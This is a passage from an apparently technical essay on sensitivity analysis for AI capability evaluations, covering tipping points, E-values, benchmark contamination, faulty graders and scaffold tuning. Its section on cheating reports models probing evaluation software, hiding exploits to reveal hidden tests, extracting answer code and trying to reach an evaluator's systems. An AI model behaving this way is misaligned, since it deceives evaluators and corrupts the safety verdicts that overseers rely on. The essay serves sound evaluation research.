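where $S$ is the probability of still being free of progression. With $\delta = 1$, the standard assumption holds. With $\delta = 0.5$, a patient who had an 80% chance of staying well has an 89% chance. The statistician fills in the missing outcomes many times at each value of $\delta$, repeats the analysis, and moves $\delta$ away from 1 until the drug's benefit disappears. There are two tipping points, because the confidence interval reaches "no effect" before the estimate does.

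When the outcome is a score, the calculation can be much simpler. *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*, a report on the TriMaster trial of diabetes drugs, gives the formula

$$\Delta = \frac{1.96\,SE - \tau}{f},$$

where $\tau$ is the measured effect, $SE$ its standard error and $f$ the fraction of patients with missing data. Suppose a drug raises a health score by 4 points with a standard error of 1, and 20% of patients have no final score. Then $\Delta = (1.96 - 4)/0.2 = -10.2$. The drug's effect on the missing patients would have to be 10.2 points lower than its effect on the others before the result lost statistical significance.

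In *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, Eriksson (2026) simulates 8,000 patients who rate their own health from 0 to 100. After adjustment for non-response, the treatment appears to add 1.23 points. Eriksson then lowers the missing scores by $\delta$ points in the treated group and by a third as much in the other group. The benefit disappears at $\delta = 7.2$, almost one standard deviation of the simulated scores. In a second simulation, with a true benefit of 4 points instead of 0.8, it disappears only at $\delta = 30.5$. Eriksson also examined 61 studies based on patient registries and found no such tipping-point analysis in any of them.

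### Causes that nobody measured

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for confounders, factors that affect both who gets a treatment and what happens to them. In one study, formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as exclusively breastfed ones (95% interval 1.8 to 8.7). The investigators adjusted for family income and several other factors, but not for smoking. Mothers who smoke may breastfeed less, and smoke may harm a baby's lungs.

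VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, calculate how much of the 3.9 such a factor could explain. Let $RR_{UD}$ be the largest factor by which it raises the risk of death, and $RR_{EU}$ the largest factor by which its frequency differs between the two groups. It can inflate the observed ratio by at most

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD}\,RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD} + RR_{EU} - 1}.$$

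If smoking raised the risk fourfold and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, $B$ would be $8/5 = 1.6$, and the ratio would fall from 3.9 to no less than 2.4. The choice of 4 and 2 is open to the objection that investigators will pick values that make their result look solid. VanderWeele and Ding therefore set both factors to the same unknown value $E$ and solve $E^2/(2E-1) = RR$, which gives the E-value:

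$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

The E-value for the risk ratio of 3.9 is about 7.3. A hidden factor would have to raise the risk of death 7.3-fold and be 7.3 times as common among formula-fed babies to explain the whole association. The E-value for the lower limit of the interval, 1.8, is 3.0.

Rosenbaum bounds, an older method, apply to studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one. Perfect matching would give both members of a pair the same chance of treatment. Rosenbaum's method lets their odds differ by a factor of up to $\Gamma$:

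$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi_{1}(1-\pi_{2})}{\pi_{2}(1-\pi_{1})} \le \Gamma,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two members' probabilities of treatment. Researchers raise $\Gamma$ from 1 and calculate the worst possible p-value at each step, until the result is no longer significant. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) applies this to Chilean pupils who had to repeat a school year, and who were then less likely to repeat another. The finding survives up to $\Gamma = 1.34$, which is not much. It means that if an unmeasured trait shifted the chance of being the one held back from 50% to a little over 57% within each pair, the finding could be due to that trait.

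### The tipping points for 38 out of 100

The arithmetic is easier for a capability test. With a threshold $T$, a score $y$ and a standard error $SE$, a gap of $T - y$ would bring the estimate to the threshold, and a gap of $T - (y + 1.96\,SE)$ would bring the upper 95% confidence limit there. For the model that solved 38 of 100 tasks against a threshold of 50%, these gaps are 12 and 2.5 percentage points.

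Both numbers are necessary, because a gap of more than 2.5 points means the model should not have passed under the developer's own rule, while a gap of more than 12 points means it is probably over the capability threshold. *Beyond the pelvis*, a study of 41 surgical patients, shows how misleading the estimate's number can be on its own. Its E-value is 16.91 for the estimate but about 1 for the confidence interval, and the result loses statistical significance if just one patient lost to follow-up had a bad outcome.

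That last figure can also be calculated for the example. The model passes if it solves 40 tasks but not if it solves 41, so the verdict flips if 3 of its 62 failures were due to the test. The estimate reaches the threshold if 12 of them were, or about one in five. A tester can read 62 transcripts, so this version of the tipping point may be the easiest to check.

### How much effort the gap represents

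A reader may have no idea whether 12 points is a lot, but can form a view about a larger budget. If the score rises by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in tokens, a gap of $g$ points corresponds to a budget multiple of

$$k = 10^{\,g/b}.$$

With $b = 10$, the gap of 2.5 points corresponds to about 1.8 times the budget, and the gap of 12 points to about 16 times. If the test allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 16 times that budget would be 40 million. AISI already tests at 50 million tokens, for about $10 per run, so many attackers could afford 40 million.

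The increase in token budget needed to close a gap depends heavily on how fast scores rise with tokens. At the 6.3 points per tenfold increase that McFadyen and colleagues measured on Humanity's Last Exam, closing a 12-point gap takes about 80 times the budget. At the rate in AISI's cybersecurity illustration, 5.4 points per doubling, it takes less than 5 times the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose by only 1 point per tenfold increase, it would take a trillion times the budget. More tokens alone would therefore not overturn that verdict, though a better scaffold still could.

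Several shortfalls can also add up, even if none looks extreme alone. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two drug trials, evoke and evoke+, whose analysts varied two assumptions about missing patients at once to find the combinations that would change the conclusion. A capability evaluator could vary the token budget and the scaffold together in the same way. At 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, four times the budget adds 6 points, so a scaffold worth another 6 would bring the example model to the threshold, if the two gains add without overlap.

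### On another scale, and with more tasks

Many statisticians would measure the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of percentage points, so that a gain near 0% or 100% counts for more than the same gain in the middle. The 38% score has log-odds of −0.49, and the 50% threshold has log-odds of 0. The standard error on this scale is 0.21, which puts the upper limit at −0.09. The table gives the tipping points on both scales, for 100 tasks and for 1,000 tasks with the same score.

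| Tasks | What reaches the threshold | Gap in points | Budget multiple at 10 points per tenfold | Gap in log-odds | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Upper limit | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | Estimate | 12 | 16 | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | Upper limit | 9.0 | 7.9 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | Estimate | 12 | 16 | 0.49 | 1.63 |

Measuring the gain in log-odds instead of percentage points makes little difference for this model, because changes on the two scales are almost proportional in the middle of the range. If a tenfold budget raises the score from 38% to 48%, the gain is 0.41 in log-odds, and the two multiples for 100 tasks are 1.6 and 16. The choice matters far more near the edges. If a model scores 5% and the threshold is 20%, a slope of 10 points per tenfold budget means the verdict flips at 32 times the budget, while the equivalent slope of 0.41 in log-odds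 puts that point at about 6,400 times.

The choice of scale can also decide a close comparison. Larger budgets raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam by 11.9 points, to 41.7%. The same gain in points would lift the example model to 49.9%, just under the line, while the same gain in log-odds would lift it to about 50.8%, just over it. An evaluator who reports the gap on one scale should at least check the other.

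Adding tasks raises the upper limit's tipping point from 2.5 to 9 points, but can never raise it past 12. VanderWeele and Ding make the same point about their measure, the E-value. A large sample makes an association certain without making it hard to explain away. Breastfeeding's association with less childhood leukaemia has a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while its association with less ovarian cancer has a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. In the earlier example, 1,000 tasks made a false pass almost inevitable when the true gap was 15 points. A reader who knew the tipping point was at most 12, and who thought a gap of 15 possible, would not have relied on that pass.

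### Judging whether such a gap is plausible

The calculation so far uses only the score, the number of tasks, the threshold and a slope, but the next step needs evidence from outside the test. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers report the E-value for the interval as well as the estimate, name the unmeasured factors they have in mind, and compare the E-value with known associations. A developer could follow the same advice by publishing both tipping points, listing the techniques its testers did not try, and reporting the gains those techniques have produced on similar tasks.

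VanderWeele and Ding also propose a comparison that needs no outside data. Researchers can calculate how much it would have mattered to leave out each factor they did measure. An evaluator can likewise remove a technique from its own set-up and see how far the score drops. The data from McFadyen and colleagues show what this could look like. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam by 17.3 points. The gain was a little over 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. All five gains exceed 2.5 points, and three exceed 12. If the example test allowed only one submission, the pass would be hard to defend. The comparison cannot cover techniques that users invent after release.

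The gain also depends on whether the user can tell if an attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not, so the 12-point tipping point falls between the two. Someone attacking a computer system can usually tell whether an exploit worked, while someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks. A 12-point gap is therefore probably more plausible for a cybersecurity threshold than for a biological one, although a benchmark of exam questions is weak evidence about either.

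The "similar tasks" condition is hard to meet. *ASSERT* (2026), a pipeline for auditing generative AI, measures how often a system violates a safety policy, not how capable it is, but it varies the elicitation in a comparable way. Switching from a natural mixture of approaches to the worst-case one changed the reported violation rate by more than 30 points for responses to people in crisis. No change of elicitation, judge or scoring rule moved the rate by more than about 6 points for inferring sensitive personal details. A developer who used the 6-point figure for crisis responses would have badly underestimated the effect of elicitation.

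### Use in AI evaluation so far

No below-threshold verdict published in 2025 or 2026 on an AI model appears to include a tipping point. The closest papers address other questions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) calculates E-values for the cues that language models rely on when comparing two entities. Entity order has an E-value of 3.28 for one small model, while entity popularity has an E-value between about 1.1 and 1.6. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes hidden confounding of various strengths and reports the share of cases in which its findings on gender bias hold.

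Other researchers vary their assumptions without solving for the point at which a conclusion changes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the main sources of uncertainty in its time horizons and the size of each. The choice of tasks alone often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) comes closer to testing a verdict, since it rescores its evidence as a stricter and a more generous rater would and checks whether its judgements change. The term "tipping point" also has another meaning in the field. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), it is the point at which a model first fails as the researchers keep rewording a programming task.

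The lack of examples is surprising because the calculation takes a minute. Anyone who knows the score, the number of tasks and the threshold can do it for a published result without the developer's cooperation. This is its main advantage over a correction, which depends on the developer's estimate of the gap. A gap of 2.5 points would overturn the verdict whatever the developer believes the gap to be.

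### What the number leaves open

A tipping point does not show how likely the gap is to exceed it. Suppose one team thinks the gap is about 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, and another thinks it is about 15 with a standard deviation of 6. Both calculate the same 12-point tipping point from the same test. If both beliefs are normally distributed, the first team puts the chance of a gap above 12 points at 1%, and the second puts it at 69%. The teams disagree only about the plausible size of the gap, which the test did not measure. Oodally and colleagues make much the same point about clinical trials, where a tipping point describes how robust a result is but does not validate any assumption about the missing patients.

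The reported number can also include a judgement of plausibility. A 2026 trial of a dementia app, reported in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”*, defined the tipping point as the shift at which either the effect lost significance or the shift itself became clinically implausible. A reader cannot tell whether a figure defined this way came from the arithmetic or from the researchers' opinion. A developer should keep the calculation separate from the judgement, especially when it is judging its own model.

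One number for the whole benchmark can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are short and 50 are long, and the model solves 30 of the short ones and 8 of the long ones. An average gap of 12 points could mean 12 points on each kind, or no gap on the short tasks and 24 points on the long ones. The second case would take the model from 16% to 40% on the tasks that matter most for an autonomous attack. Rosenbaum's $\Gamma$ has a related problem. It bounds the largest bias in any matched pair, so a few extreme pairs can make a sound study look fragile. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) points this out and bounds quantiles of the bias instead. An evaluator could similarly report a separate tipping point for each length of task, or the number of failures that would have to be spurious to overturn the verdict.

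A high tipping point can also be falsely reassuring when the error lies elsewhere. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested stroke treatment policies that a computer had learned from medical records. One policy's apparent benefit had an E-value between 18 and 302, depending on an assumption about the standard error. The paper argues that these high values are misleading because the confounding was in the reward that the policy had learned to maximise. A capability test can fail in the same way if its tasks do not resemble the dangerous ones. For example, a 30-point tipping point on a biology quiz would offer little reassurance if the threshold concerns practical help in a laboratory.

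VanderWeele and Ding refuse to set a cut-off for the E-value because they think the 0.05 cut-off for p-values has done enough harm. But a developer following a safety framework needs a cut-off to decide whether stricter safeguards apply, and requiring a minimum tipping point is equivalent to adding a margin. For example, a model passes if it solves 32 tasks or fewer, whether the developer requires the upper limit's tipping point to be at least 8 points or adds an 8-point margin to the upper limit.

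The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a trial of therapies for people who have lost language after a stroke, says the researchers will call a result equivocal if plausible values of $\delta$ can overturn it. Under that rule, a score of 38 out of 100 would be neither a pass nor a fail if a gap of 2.5 points is plausible, as the measured gains suggest. To pass even with a gap of 17.3 points, the largest of the five gains from repeated submission, a model could solve at most 24 of the 100 tasks, or 298 of 1,000.

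## Tests also overstate capability, so the net error may point either way

A tipping point shows how far a score could be too low, but a score can also be too high. A score cannot exceed accessible capability if real users have the tester's set-up and every counted success is genuine. Many tests don't meet both conditions. The model may have seen the questions in training or may cheat, and the tester may tell it which answers are right or keep only the best of several attempts. If these errors together outweigh the elicitation gap, the score is above accessible capability, and a developer who adds a margin makes the estimate less accurate.

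A developer who wants to pass a model could therefore argue that the upward and downward errors roughly cancel, but that depends on how large each error is on the tasks the threshold concerns.

### Questions the model has seen before

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that models train on test questions. The researchers tested four public base models (models that have had only their initial training) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, together with the reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. None of this text was in the input, so the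 model had almost certainly trained on it.

To see how much the leaks had raised scores, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points, Hy3-preview-Base 1.3 and MiMo-V2.5-Base 5.0. ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last.

These figures are rough estimates of the bias. Marking a leaked question wrong is too harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak. This lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, though it could surely solve more than 4% of such exercises unaided. But the researchers counted a leak only if the model reproduced the whole question and answer, so they missed any question that it remembered without reciting. The true inflation could be more or less than 16.6 points.

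In a controlled experiment, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data containing varying numbers of copies of a maths test. Scores rose with the number of copies because the models memorised the test, not because they became better at maths. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the experiment is better evidence that contamination inflates scores than of how much it inflates them in frontier models.

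Testers can also change the questions and see whether the score holds. A benchmark called MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from an existing test and updates the grading to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also appears to have had information that the tasks didn't provide, since on 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark it stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

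### Cheating during the test

A model can also get the right answer in a way the task forbids. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined this in capture-the-flag tasks. AISI counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope, such as searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system other than the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

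All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 67 of 475 runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI calls these figures lower bounds because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases. They are also rates of attempts, which can fail. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. The study therefore shows how much cheating a tester who doesn't read transcripts might miss, not that AISI's own scores are too high. Asking the models is not a substitute for reading transcripts,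 since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Opus 4.7 also left no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

METR (2026) found in June that the way evaluators treat cheating can matter a lot. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

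| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its capability and counting it as success could overstate it. Honest performance probably lies between 11.3 and 270 hours, a range too wide to be useful. METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

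The same choice can decide whether a model passes, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, cheats on 12 and gets the right answer each time it cheats. It solves 32 of the other 88. Its score is 32% if cheating counts as failure, 36% if the tester discards those runs, and 44% if cheating counts as success. If the upper limit of the interval must be below 50%, the model passes with a score of 32% or 36% but not with 44%.

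In cybersecurity, scoring every cheat as a failure can also hide the capability that the threshold is about. One AISI task was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. That run should not count as solving the task, but a real attacker has no rules to follow and would want a model that looks for another way in. Testers should score such runs separately and treat them as evidence about the threshold.

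### Feedback and repeated attempts

Many tests let a model try several times and count the task as solved if any attempt is right. This score is realistic only for users who can recognise the right attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it, so a user who cannot recognise the right attempt could expect to gain at most 9.3 points.

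Such a user might not even get the 9.3, because the score without feedback still counts any correct submission, including one the model later abandoned. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

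Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (a harness is another name for a scaffold). They ran each of three models five times on every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the benchmark's own tests picked the best attempt, the average score rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. When the model had to choose its best attempt without those tests, the average rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Knowing which attempt was right therefore added about 10 points.

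These 10 points are an error only if the users the threshold describes cannot check their attempts, which is more likely in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester who uses one protocol for both fields may overstate capability in biology while measuring it about right in cybersecurity.

### Choosing the scaffold on the scored tasks

Efforts to reduce under-elicitation can themselves produce an upward error. A tester may try many scaffolds on the same benchmark and report the best score. Let $m(s)$ be the true average score with scaffold $s$ and $\hat m(s)$ the score the tester observes. Then

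$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_s \hat m(s)\Bigr] \ge \max_s m(s),$$

because the highest observed score is likely to owe something to luck. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good and would each solve 38% of such tasks on average. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.85 points. If the ten results were independent, the best would average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 45.5%. The tester would see an improvement of 7.5 points that doesn't exist. In practice the scaffolds run on the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and the excess is smaller.

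Tuning a scaffold over many rounds can inflate a score by more than luck would, because the changes may suit the particular tasks used for tuning. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) warns that a long enough search on a fixed set of tasks can raise the score while performance on other tasks stays the same or gets worse. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. Wang and colleagues had an automated process revise a scaffold over five rounds, using results from the same tasks they would score it on. The average single-attempt score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, and the benefit carried over poorly to new tasks.

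Tuning sometimes helps much more than that. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, which have unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback, the same team found that revising the scaffold for each game did 80% better than retrying with a fixed one. Testers therefore shouldn't dismiss gains from tuning, but they should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another. This keeps lucky selection from inflating the score, although the score may still be too low if nobody tried the best scaffold.

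### Passing a test and doing the job

An automated grader may accept work that a real user would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a human or a model. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided every approval rate by 68% to allow for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate for AI patches was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automated tests.

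The 24 points are a poor estimate of how much a dangerous-capability test overstates capability. METR expects that better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the rejected patches, and the models had only one attempt, while human developers revise their work after feedback. Part of the difference therefore comes from under-elicitation. Maintainers also rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which would not bother someone who only wants a working exploit. The rejections that matter for a threshold are those of code that did not solve the problem. The models are also old; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

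### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty grading can also push scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the instructions did not request. If no honest solution could pass the tests for those 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the benchmark.

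The audit also found that all the frontier models it tested had some of the problems or solutions in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. In cases like this, the leak may have offset the error from the faulty tests almost exactly, because the model could perhaps have written a working fix anyway and needed the leak only for a name that the tests required.

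A faulty test lowers the score only if the model's solution was otherwise correct, so the loss is probably smaller than the number of faulty tests suggests. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the automated grader on 27 issues and found that it had rejected a valid patch in only one case. But the sample included older and weaker models, whose failed patches were probably wrong for other reasons as well. For a model that writes correct code most of the time, faulty tests could account for a large share of its remaining failures.

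OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark was lax tests, which let incomplete work pass. The other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which mostly lower scores and by this count outnumber lax tests by more than two to one. They may also partly explain why larger token budgets barely helped on this benchmark. But the audit first filtered tasks partly by looking at failed attempts, so it may have missed lax tests that models passed easily.

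The audit of tasks doesn't cover cheating, which also affected this benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. On net, SWE-Bench Pro could therefore overstate the capability of models that copied and understate that of the others.

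### A second bias for 38 out of 100

In the earlier example, a model solved 38 of 100 tasks, and its developer estimated an elicitation gap of 15 points with a standard uncertainty of 6. Suppose the developer now rewrites some of the tasks so that the model cannot have seen them, and concludes that familiarity had raised the score by 8 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4. Adding the biases with their signs gives

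$$\delta = -15 + 8 = -7,$$

so the net gap is 7 points and the corrected score is 45%. The uncertainties still accumulate:

$$u_c = \sqrt{4.85^2 + 6^2 + 4^2} \approx 8.7.$$

With a coverage factor of 2, the interval runs from about 28% to 62%. The table compares this result with two other cases, one with no upward bias and one where the upward bias exactly cancels the elicitation gap. All three cases assume normal errors and an uncertainty of 4 points in the upward bias.

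| Upward bias | Corrected score | Interval | Chance that accessible capability is above 50% | Most solved that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% to 68% | 65% | 20 |
| 8 points | 45% | 28% to 62% | 28% | 26 |
| 15 points | 38% | 21% to 55% | 8% | 32 |

The 8-point bias moves the best estimate from above the threshold to below it, which could change the decision of a developer who uses the best estimate alone. Under the rule that the upper limit must be below 50%, the model still does not pass. It also does not pass if the two biases cancel exactly, because the corrected score is still 38% but the uncertainty in both bias estimates raises the upper limit from 47.5% to 55%. A model that scores 38% passes only if the upward bias exceeds about 20 points, which would mean that more than half of its 38 successes were false.

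A developer who has measured neither bias can't claim this result by saying that the two biases probably cancel. Saying so assumes that the net gap is zero and, if the developer keeps the original interval, that there is no uncertainty about the gap.

### Errors on different tasks do not cancel

The calculation also assumes that both errors concern the same mixture of tasks. An evaluator cannot subtract the 13 to 16 points that two agents lost on altered software tasks from another model's score on a biology test, since the biology test may not have leaked.

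Even on one benchmark, the two kinds of error can affect different tasks. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are short and 50 are long, and that all the false successes are on short tasks while all the missed successes are on long ones.

| Tasks | Solved in the test | False successes | Missed successes | Accessible capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 30 (60%) | 8 | 0 | 22 (44%) |
| 50 long | 8 (16%) | 0 | 15 | 23 (46%) |
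| All 100 | 38 (38%) | 8 | 15 | 45 (45%) |

The net gap across the benchmark is 7 points, but the gap on the long tasks is 30. If the threshold concerns autonomous attacks that take days, errors on short tasks do not offset the gap on long ones, and subtracting them hides most of it.

Some evidence supports this pattern. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and distribute them less widely. The leaks in ERNIE only partly fit this explanation. The model reproduced 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but none of HellaSwag or PIQA, two much easier tests of common sense. A developer therefore cannot infer leaks from difficulty and has to check its own tasks for them.

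Better evidence comes from *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated process to tune scaffolds and then ran each model up to 128 times per task. The repeated runs separated tasks that a model solved more often after tuning from tasks that it could solve only after tuning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a small model with a tuned scaffold beat a model four times its size with a basic one when each had a single attempt. But on the hard questions, the small model solved 71% at least once in 128 attempts with the basic scaffold and 71% to 73% with the tuned ones, while the larger model solved 78%. On LawBench, a set of legal questions, tuning added 25 points to the single-attempt score, but 21 of those came from questions that the model could already answer within 64 attempts. A tester who tunes a scaffold can therefore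 raise the average score a lot and still miss much of what is possible on the hard tasks.

The same study has cases where the basic scaffold hid an ability completely. To answer a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, a model needed to look up a name it had just found. The basic scaffold searched for the original question again and never reached the right page in 128 runs. With the tuned scaffold, the model reached it in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. On hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, tuning raised the share solved at least once from 83% to 89–92%. Overestimates elsewhere on the benchmark would not offset failures like these.

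### What would settle the sign

A developer could settle the direction of the net error by examining its own successes and failures. If $a$ of the 38 successes are false and better elicitation would turn $b$ of the 62 failures into successes, then

$$A = 38 - a + b,$$

and the sign of the net gap depends on whether $b$ is larger than $a$.

To find $a$, testers can read the transcripts of successful runs for cheating, rewrite the tasks to remove familiar questions, and rerun them with only the feedback and number of attempts that the stated users would have. Experts can check whether the accepted answers would work in practice. To find $b$, testers first correct failures caused by faulty grading, then give the remaining tasks a larger budget and a scaffold tuned on other tasks. They need separate counts for short and long tasks, or for whatever other division the threshold concerns.

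One hundred tasks may be too few to show which error is more common. With $a = 8$ and $b = 15$, the net gap for this sample is 7 points. But if false and missed successes were equally common among tasks of this kind, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about 21% of the time. If the same proportions held, the developer would need a little over 200 tasks for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

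The count of false successes, $a$, is also more reliable than the count of missed successes, $b$. Testers can find most false successes by inspecting existing work, though they may miss some cheating. They can find missed successes only by trying techniques that succeed, so $b$ omits any success that would have required a technique they did not try. If $b$ exceeds $a$ and the inspection was thorough, the score is too low. If $a$ exceeds $b$, the score may be too high, or the testers may have stopped trying new techniques too soon.

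## Testing cannot bound the gap

Testers can find missed successes only with techniques they have tried, so some researchers conclude that no amount of testing can put an upper limit on a model's capability. On their view, every verdict that a model is below a threshold also depends on assumptions that the tests cannot check.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a model's successes in testing set a lower bound on its capability, but its failures don't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether another set-up would have worked. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

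A 20-point margin would have covered less than a third of that gap. But a better-equipped team did find what the original test had missed, so the example doesn't prove that every evaluator must be badly wrong, only that one can be. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raise a problem that better scaffolds would not fix. A model can pick up skills from the material in front of it while it works, so one that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task may look safe and still learn the missing parts during the task.

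### The assumptions behind a pass

Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists what an evaluator has to assume to get from "we could not make the model do this" to "the model is safe to release". For existing models, they name three assumptions and ask whether a developer could justify each one. Their answers depend on whether the danger is a person misusing the model or the model acting on its own.

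| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Possible, if they can find every route that malicious people would find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that humans miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | Possible, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear, because the model may succeed in ways that don't need the tested skill |
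| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's capability | Possible, if they have tools and access that attackers lack | Unclear, because they would have to get close to the model's true limit |

The middle assumption, that a model able to do the dangerous task could also do the test task, is easy to overlook. Without it, failing the test cannot rule out the dangerous task. If an attacker can reach the same result by a different route, the model's failure on the test is weak evidence about the danger, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not help.

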